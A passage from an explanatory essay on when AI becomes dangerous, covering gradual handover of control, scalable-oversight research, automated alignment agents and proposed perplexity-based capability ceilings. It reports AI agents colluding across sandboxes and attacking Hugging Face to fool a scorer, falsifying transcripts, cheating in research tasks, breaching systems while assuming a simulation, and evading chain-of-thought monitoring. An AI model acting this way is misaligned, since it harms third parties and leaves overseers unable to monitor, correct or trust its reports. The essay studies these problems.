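Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that these accounts leave out opposition. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse, such as companies using their profits to influence governments, but not feedback that would slow it down. He says that people interpret what is happening to them and organise, and that major social conflict over AI is likely well before they lose control. He cites the historian Alex Roland's view that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

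Jedlička goes further and suggests that the expectation of very powerful AI could disrupt society before such AI exists. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a sound bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. He offers historical cases as illustrations, not proof. They don't show that resistance to AI would succeed, but they do make it less believable that people would lose power smoothly.

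Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They think people might notice the problem and still fail to stop it, because pressure in one area undermines the defences in another. For instance, if wages collapsed and voters won generous state payments, people would depend on the state for their income while the state depended less on them. Christiano expects that some countries would slow down but then fall behind economically and militarily. This reply is strong if one country slows down alone, but much weaker if the few countries that lead in AI agree to slow down together.

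Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute that companies face pressure to hand control to AI. They expect companies to keep AI under control because uncontrolled AI makes expensive mistakes. This reasoning holds for mistakes the company pays for. But a bank that automates its loan decisions doesn't pay for a gradual decline in human influence over the economy, so its financial interest doesn't protect against that decline.

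Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They propose tracking it, for example by measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. No one has shown that human influence is already falling in the way they describe.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

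In November 2026, Altman returned to the DealBook Summit, where he had played down the AGI moment two years earlier. Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман предупреди за опасността AI да поеме контрола над бъдещето* reports that he said he and Greg Brockman deeply believed people should remain in charge of the future. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he called handing control to AI a "terrible idea" that people in Silicon Valley increasingly discuss or even advocate. He added that he and Brockman disagree about the risks and how to prevent a handover.

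Business Today reports that Altman wanted companies to account for competitive pressure and accidental as well as deliberate transfers of control. Those are largely the mechanisms Kulveit and colleagues describe. He also said it would be "very bad" if AI companies treated the next four years like the last four.

Altman's position had shifted during the year. *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that he told Forbes in February that he ultimately wanted to hand the leadership of OpenAI to an AI, and that he should be the most willing person to do so. By June, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were calling full automation dangerous and saying that people's long-term role would include deciding what is worth doing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.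 One AI chief executive would not disempower humanity, but if a company run by AI did better than its rivals, they would have a strong reason to copy it. The handover that Altman opposes could then happen one company at a time.

A week after the summit, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on a dispute between the leading AI companies. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, unnamed sources told Axios that some Anthropic employees close to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that people would and should safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI executive, publicly rejected any such transfer.

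Anthropic disputed the report. Its spokesperson said that Amodei had always supported human supervision and that the company trained Claude to preserve human control. According to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Amodei called the suggestion absurd and said that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. The report is weak evidence of the company's intentions because it relies on anonymous sources and Anthropic's rivals have an interest in the story. Obsolete argues more broadly that the AI companies are already trying to replace people with machines and that nobody voted for it.

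The idea has supporters, some of them reluctant. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of an unnamed AI laboratory who did not want AI to rule but saw no other option once superintelligence arrives. He preferred AI rule to his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

Altman, too, has associated giving up control with systems far more capable than people. But competition could make companies and governments delegate important decisions well before such systems exist. If people wait for superintelligence before choosing which decisions humans should keep, they may already have given up many of them.

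### How able would AI have to be?

| Route | Lowest ability required | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| One AI out-thinks everyone | Far above the best humans at planning, hacking and weapons research | Goals opposed to ours and, for Bostrom, a large lead over rivals |
| Many copies overpower people | About the level of a skilled professional at nearly all remote work | Very many copies, shared hostile aims, secrecy, and control of machines |
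| People hand over decisions | About human level at most work, and less where mistakes are cheap | Strong competition, and too little organised resistance |

An AGI that matched only the median adult probably could not overpower humanity, since millions of unskilled copies could not design weapons or take over well-defended computers. The many-copies argument requires something closer to the AGI defined in OpenAI's Charter. It also requires many more copies than anyone could run at first if each copy were expensive.

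A gradual handover of control could begin with weaker systems, because a company can automate one kind of decision at a time. It would become hard to reverse only once AI could replace people in most essential work, including some physical work. Each step would also make a takeover easier by giving AI systems more of the money, machines and weapons that human-level copies could not easily seize.

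## Does oversight fail only when AI surpasses its overseers?

Neither a takeover nor a gradual handover would get far if people could see what AI systems were doing and correct them. Oversight therefore provides the strongest argument that the dangers begin only at superintelligence. Developers train AI by judging its work, and they can't judge work they don't understand. Experts can catch an AI's mistakes and train it to stop making them while it is no more capable than they are, but not once it is far more capable.

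### Judging work that nobody can follow

Developers shape the behaviour of chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes several answers, people choose the one they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. This rewards whatever looks good to the people choosing. People who cook can usually spot a bad recipe, but if a model hides a flaw in a million lines of code and the reviewers miss it, training rewards the flawed code.

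OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, so the company's alignment methods would not scale to superintelligence. OpenAI formed a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to solve the problem within four years, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both men left.

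The announcement supports Altman's claim less than it seems to. According to one footnote, the team targeted superintelligence rather than AGI because nobody knew how fast AI would develop and it preferred to aim for the harder problem. That does not imply that supervising AGI would be easy. In another footnote, the team warns that other assumptions could fail, including that models can't detect and undermine supervision during training. A model could learn to do that long before it was much smarter than its supervisors.

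Leopold Aschenbrenner, who contributed to the announcement, later made the same case more starkly in *Situational Awareness*, in the section "IIIc. Superalignment". He agrees that human feedback works very well for teaching current models rules such as not lying. But he thinks people supervising superhuman agents would be "like first graders trying to supervise people with multiple doctorates", and would have to trust systems they could not check.

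Collin Burns and his colleagues at OpenAI could not experiment on a superintelligence, so in *Weak-to-strong generalization* they had a model at the level of GPT-2 supervise the far more capable GPT-4. The small model supplied the training answers, many of them wrong. GPT-4 still performed well above GPT-2's level, almost as well as GPT-3.5, and it solved some hard problems that the small model had got wrong. GPT-4 had probably learned how to do most of the tasks already, so the weak answers only had to indicate which task was intended.

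This was encouraging because it suggested that people might get good work out of a system they can't fully check. But GPT-4 fell short of its own best performance, and it had no reason to mislead its supervisor, so the experiment could not show what would happen with a model that did.

### How success falls as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested oversight against models that were trying to defeat it. In four games, language models of different abilities played an attacker, which tries to deceive or escape, and a guard, which tries to stop it.

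The measure of general ability is the Elo score, a chess rating system, taken here from a website where people compare models' answers. A player who trails by D points has a 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)) chance of winning, so with a 400-point lead, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the attacker has a 400-point lead in general ability.

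| Game | What the guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out, with four other villagers, which player is secretly the enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and oversees the next. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If a 400-point gap took four steps and each worked 80% of the time, the whole chain would work 41% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game and found that extra steps don't help when the attacker has an advantage over a guard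 of equal general ability.

Oversight generally succeeds less often as the overseer falls further behind the system, with no special threshold at the human level. Success also depends on what the overseer has to check. In the games Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gained more from extra general ability than attackers did, but in Backdoor Code attackers gained more.

Some tasks also have a point beyond which more intelligence brings no advantage. A superintelligence can't beat a competent person at noughts and crosses. A simple program can also check every step of a formal mathematical proof, whoever wrote it. People might therefore still be able to reliably oversee some superhuman work after they can no longer oversee much less advanced work that is harder to check.

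The percentages are rough. In the Backdoor code games, even the strongest attackers did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest guards, so the 10% estimate comes from extending a trend beyond what Engels and colleagues observed. Stronger models were more likely to produce a working flaw, but no better at hiding one. The researchers also told the models to deceive, and role-playing an escaping AI is very different from actually escaping.

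Even a small chance of failure adds up if people have to succeed repeatedly. Engels and colleagues suppose that each round of oversight has a probability p of failing, and that one failure means permanent loss of control. The chance of keeping control through n rounds is (1 − p)^n. Loss of control becomes more likely than not after seven rounds if p is 10%, and after 69 rounds if p is 1%. At one round a year, seven rounds would take seven years, which gives people time to improve their methods, but they would take only 14 months if a new generation of AI arrived every two months.

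### One critical try

Engels and colleagues write that people "may only get one chance" to control or align the first superhuman systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the first critical try. Success with weaker systems is poor evidence that the same methods will work on superhuman ones, because a system that behaves well while it has no chance of winning against its overseers may change once it has one.

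In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares gave a reason to expect the change to be sudden. He argued that an AI's abilities will at some point start to work far outside the situations it trained on, while its good behaviour will not, and he called this the "sharp left turn". An AI that is wrong about physics will build machines that don't work, and these failures correct its false beliefs. Its bad goals aren't corrected in the same way, because it can pursue them very competently. The usual analogy is evolution. Natural selection shaped people to have descendants and gave them brains that could eventually get them to the Moon, but people also used those brains to invent contraception.

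In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano agrees that developers must get alignment right the first time with a system capable of taking over, but he denies that they can learn nothing beforehand. Weaker systems will also cheat, deceive and try to get around restrictions, and developers can study why. If capability grows in small steps, the first system that could take over will be only slightly more capable than systems people have already studied. OpenAI's plan to release successive models and learn from each one relies on the same idea.

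Small steps in ability can still produce large changes in behaviour. An AI that would certainly be caught stealing money has a reason not to try, but a slightly more capable one that would get away with it does not. Christiano's reply therefore depends on developers finding out what a system would do if it could succeed, which is much harder than observing what it does now. It also depends on having enough time between systems, and an intelligence explosion would leave very little.

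### AI that aligns its successors

If people can't supervise superintelligence, they might build an AI that can. OpenAI's 2023 plan was to create a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run many copies of it, and have them align stronger systems step by step. OpenAI would use AI to help evaluate other AI, and automate the search for bad behaviour and its causes inside a model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them.

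AI agents can now do some of this research. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* examined whether language models could help align systems smarter than people. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, agents outperformed human researchers on the weak-to-strong problem.

A larger study followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and making claims that a source doesn't support. Five agents worked on each fault. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received the model's scores on several public tests. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours, and it shared its results with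 the other four.

Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. They also hid one test for each fault from the agents. For all ten faults, the best method did better than the original model on the hidden test, and the improvement held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The study also collected ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours to develop them. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the AI closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while people closed 20%. The comparison favors the AI, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score and the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared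 with $150 for a human researcher, so many attempts are affordable.

The experiment closest to OpenAI's plan had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were two points apart on Epoch's index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace. This was a case of a weaker model aligning a stronger one, but the gap in capability was tiny compared with the one between people and a superintelligence.

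The method works only for faults that people already know how to measure, so there will be no test for a fault that first appears in a stronger model. Other faults may show up only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment take much longer. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than ability, which is easier to measure. The models' ability to follow instructions also dropped for all ten faults, and the check for damage could miss a drop of about ten points.

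#### Can people trust the researcher?

An AI that does alignment research could also sabotage it, or do it badly in ways nobody notices. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis and others that these failures are most dangerous where flawed human judgement lets errors through. Chen's group avoided the problem by choosing faults where a test can show whether a method works. Much of the research needed to control superintelligence is harder to judge, including research on oversight itself.

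Even in this study, the researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents reran the same method hoping for a lucky score, but eight tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of the reported results came from the cheating attempts. Chen and colleagues note, however, that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a researcher more intent on high scores could tamper with the scoring.

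A defender of the plan can reply that people need to trust only a human-level automated researcher, whose experiments they can repeat and whose reasoning they can follow. That is much easier than checking a superintelligence. But if this first researcher had a hidden fault, it could pass the fault on to its successor, which people would be less able to check. The mistake that eventually led people to lose control could therefore happen at AGI, even if its effects appeared only at superintelligence.

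### The July attack

If oversight fails only at superintelligence, people should still be able to oversee the systems of 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills in environments meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

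The agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to gain power. OpenAI had accidentally given many of them impossible tasks. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone. The case fits a wider finding by Anthropic that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

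OpenAI had warnings that its staff could understand. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the company knew in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and the staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week after it happened. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

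Oversight therefore failed without a large gap in ability, partly because there was so much work to check. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and reading 10,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person about ten months of full-time work. People need AI to help them read that much, and then they have to trust that AI as well as the records.

Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, though only on a small scale. Where the agents explained why, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. But people rely on the same transcripts to find out what an agent did.

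The investigation had limits too. The three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and did not examine its planned repairs. OpenAI could redact confidential information, but the researchers write that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### When a model thinks it is in a test

Anthropic had similar trouble. Its assessment of its four known incidents describes Claude models breaking into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected.

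The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence it had seen, individually, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Stronger evidence that the systems were real did not significantly change what it did. It gave up its original plan only when the researchers told it unambiguously that it was on the real internet. Reminding it which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% if it came three steps earlier.

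Anthropic's checks before release had not shown that the model would behave this badly. Such checks depend on a model behaving in tests as it would in real use. But a model that infers it may be in a test could behave better in order to pass, or worse because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Either requires only enough knowledge to guess what a test looks like, not superhuman ability.

Anthropic has since recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. But whenever the newer models did so, they had first stated that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so the test can't show whether they would have stopped in a real environment.

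### Reading the model's reasoning

If a model's behaviour in tests is hard to interpret, reading its reasoning might help. Current models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer or act. Overseers can search it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. The July investigators could learn what the agents were trying to do largely because the agents had written it down.

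GPT-6 Astra made chain-of-thought monitoring harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign that it hid reasoning inside ordinary text. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on these results, predicts that within a year this kind of monitoring will very probably be inadequate for OpenAI's purposes.

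Astra also uses a looped design, in which the network processes the same material several times before it writes anything, so more reasoning can happen without appearing as text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed, less by Astra itself than by the prospect that other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. A system could become hard to oversee without becoming more intelligent, because its developers chose a more efficient design.

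OpenAI's other results suggest the opposite. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that Astra is better aligned, which is plausible, but a model that hid misbehaviour better would also receive fewer flags. Evidence that a model behaves well becomes weaker as the model gets harder to monitor, even if its behaviour really is improving.

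### Caught and repaired?

The events of 2026 fit the continuity view in several ways. People found out what the agents had done, stopped them and published accounts of it. OpenAI paused new training for two weeks, isolated its test environments better, added monitoring and deactivated the unreleased model that had played a key part. It also built a test based on the incident that gives a model a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that in this test GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

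That repair may not have lasted. In September, OpenAI shelved the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Press Trust of India reported the same month that an agent in a training run had got past limits on its internet access on 20 September, and that OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models.

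The shelving supports both sides. Tests found the problem before the public got the model, as Christiano would hope. But the good behaviour OpenAI had measured in Astra apparently did not carry over fully to the next model, which is the kind of failure Soares fears. This failure is weak evidence for his sharp left turn, because the fault was visible and the change was far less sudden and dangerous than the one he describes.

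How well the repairs last depends largely on whether they fix the causes. The Next Web reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. Developers can work on that cause, though it is hard to remove completely. Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause, although the fault has become less common in its newer models. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to check whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the causes of an incident.

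Altman, too, told Fortune that nobody should treat alignment as a problem to solve once and set aside, Mint reports. In her post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the July investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

Oversight has already failed with systems well short of superintelligence, because there was too much to read, because a model misjudged whether it was in a test, or because people saw a warning and carried on. The failures of 2026 differed from those the superalignment team feared, since investigators could understand what the agents had done, and largely why, once they looked. No one has yet had to oversee a system whose work is beyond every expert, so the argument that human judgement fails at that point still stands.

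A gradual transition to superintelligence can provide warnings, but somebody still has to act on them. OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sign in late May and the attack in July. It could have stopped the evaluation in June, but its staff decided that it didn't need to.

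## Where should limits be set?

If OpenAI had set a limit before its June evaluation, the staff on duty would only have had to check whether the models had reached it. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed four kinds of limit, and each makes the most sense if danger begins where its supporters think it does.

| Limit | Where the danger is supposed to begin | What somebody has to measure |
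|---|---|---|
| A ban on superintelligence | When AI surpasses people at nearly everything | Whether a planned system would do so |
| A line for each dangerous ability | When AI gets good enough at one dangerous skill | Performance on tests of that skill |
| A series of ceilings on general ability | At no single point, because it grows with ability and sometimes jumps | General ability, and how well people can monitor it |
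| A limit on pace | When AI improves faster than people can make it safe | The speed of progress, or the effort going into it |

### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

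The unusual list of signatories includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. In the institute's poll of 2,000 American adults, about 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be built, or should not be built until it is proven safe and controllable, and 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The poll needs some caution because the institute wants the ban, but 5% is very low.

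People who disagree about much else can sign partly because the ban would restrict so little. Hospitals could still use AI to read X-rays, and companies could still sell coding assistants. OpenAI's founders made a similar argument in 2023, warning against applying the same standards to systems "far below this bar", as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports. If loss of control is the only irreversible danger, and it begins only at superintelligence, a single strict rule at that point is enough to address the worst case.

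Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, objected that nobody could turn such a vague statement into policy. The condition for lifting the ban is also hard to meet, because scientists can't reach a consensus by experimenting on a system that nobody has built. Supporters can reply that this difficulty is a good reason for a ban.

The definition might not cover a million copies of an AGI working together, since no single copy would have to be superintelligent. It also would not cover a system that far surpassed people only at AI research, so the system's owner could legally use it to design the next model. If progress then accelerated, a regulator might have only months between the last legal system and the first illegal one. A ban therefore also needs an earlier limit, probably at the automation of AI research, but the statement's signatories did not propose one.

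### A line for each dangerous ability

The large AI companies already base limits on what a model can do, and they promise extra safeguards when a model reaches one. Examples are OpenAI's High and Critical levels, Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels", whose subjects include cyberattack, weapons and the automation of AI research.

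None of these limits depends on a definition of AGI. A tester can check whether a model can break into a well-protected computer without first deciding whether the model is as intelligent as a person. So a company can't delay the safeguards by arguing about what counts as AGI.

Companies can define a limit even for self-improvement without mentioning AGI. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model is Critical in this category if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist. It is also Critical if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from its model o1 to o3, in about four weeks and keep up that pace for several months. That step took five times as long in 2024. The second test is easier to check, but a model meets it only after months of rapid progress. If the company waited four months to be sure, it would by then have gone through about four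 generations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. Developers of such models have to test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists four risks to assess: cyberattack, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

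Computing power is easy to measure, but it is becoming a worse guide to a model's ability. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers models above 10^26. If Anthropic and the law count operations in the same way, some of the strongest models fall outside the law's definition. The European threshold is ten times lower, but if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in a little over two years a developer could match a 10^26 model with less than 10^25 operations.

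Limits based on single abilities also depend on people knowing what to test. They suit cyberattack, a skill that people can name and measure, but are much less useful against behaviour that nobody expected. A hacking test would not have shown, for example, that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents would cooperate without permission in July. These limits don't cover a gradual handover of decisions to AI either, because no single skill causes it.

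In company frameworks, the same firm sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now thinks voluntary measures are not enough and only law can ensure every company complies, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

### Ceilings along the continuum

If danger grows with general ability, and new skills sometimes appear without warning, developers could agree to a series of capability limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were good enough for systems up to the next limit.

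On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure for setting such ceilings. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most methods for building AI mainly harness an ability that comes from pretraining, a much simpler process in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how well the model has learned to do this.

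#### How perplexity works

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, a tester takes text that the model has not seen, notes the probability p that it gave to each token that really came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln p

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69, so the log-perplexity is their average, 0.92, and the perplexity is about 2.5. On average, the model was as uncertain as somebody choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. A better model might have given 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6, for a log-perplexity of 0.74 and a perplexity of 2.1. Developers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

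*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives the main figures from Pachocki's post. OpenAI measured them on text from its internal code that it had kept out of training.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI found or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
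| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | About 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki thinks that AI could help make fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that progress might then move faster than monitoring and safety work. He therefore wants developers to commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which Astra has already made harder.

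Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman turned the idea into company policy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and for developers to have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. The first threshold should depend on monitorability. They write that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future, and they think every leading laboratory should make the same commitment.

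This differs greatly from the DealBook remark of 2024. If limits have to rise in steps, and the first step depends on a problem that today's models already cause, then serious safety concerns begin before superintelligence. But Altman and Brockman still direct the limits at superintelligence, and they want to keep building smarter AI. They also speak of ability "relative to people", which perplexity alone can't measure, because a model's score on OpenAI's code doesn't show how far it is ahead of a human programmer.

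#### What the score misses

Mint's *Explained* lists four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Developers train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It leaves out what happens after pretraining, including the chain-of-thought reasoning that has made models much more capable. Text is never perfectly predictable, so the score has an unknown minimum. As models approach it, small improvements in the score will go with larger gains in ability, so the ceilings would have to get closer together.

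Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve, which AI companies rarely do, and welcomed Pachocki's openness. But he thinks pretraining loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly because reinforcement learning can make a model much stronger without changing the loss. He compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the results:

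| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ceiling at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is 12 points stronger. GPT-4o and o3 have almost identical losses, but they are 22 points apart, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace.

OpenAI's graph supports him for part of the period it covers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the perplexity score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress in between came from training after pretraining. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3. Perplexity may therefore be a better guide to progress in 2026 than it was in 2024, but it may not remain one.

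Kaplan's other two drawbacks concern how companies would respond to a limit. A developer could change its training to worsen the score without weakening the model. Or it could train a smaller base model and make up the difference with more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A limit on pretraining alone could therefore make AI less safe. Anthropic's larger models also do somewhat better on its automated tests of misalignment, though Kaplan warns that models increasingly recognise such tests.

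Kaplan concedes to OpenAI that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning internally, without writing it in the chain of thought. That is a good reason to connect a limit on pretraining with monitoring, even if the limit isn't enough by itself. He would track pretraining together with a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

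Better prediction does not always mean more correct answers either, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose two models answer questions with two options. The first always gives the right option a probability of 0.51, so its top choice is always correct, and its log-perplexity is 0.67. The second gives the right option 0.99 nine times out of ten and 0.01 the tenth time. It gets 10% of the questions wrong, but its log-perplexity is 0.47, and a lower score means better prediction. A confident model can therefore score better than a more accurate one, as long as its confidence is usually justified.

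#### Would a flawed ceiling still help?

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examines the simplest version of the plan, in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least a few months. It shows that a developer could easily cheat. For example, a very capable model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to any text containing that letter. That trick would be obvious, but auditors would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones.

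They also worry about overhang, meaning progress that companies have made but not yet used. If a ceiling stopped new training runs for a year while researchers kept finding better algorithms, a company could use all those algorithms at once when the ceiling rose. They find it plausible that today's base models are good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could build smarter AI despite the ceiling.

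Even so, they support the proposal. Delay is worthwhile unless the later catch-up does more harm than the delay did good, and companies could improve a crude standard once they had one. Comparing laboratories also seems feasible. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, backed OpenAI's initiative and, with OpenAI's permission, tested a Microsoft base model on the same text. It scored 0.819, roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was possible only because both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so Suleyman suggested measuring per byte of text instead.

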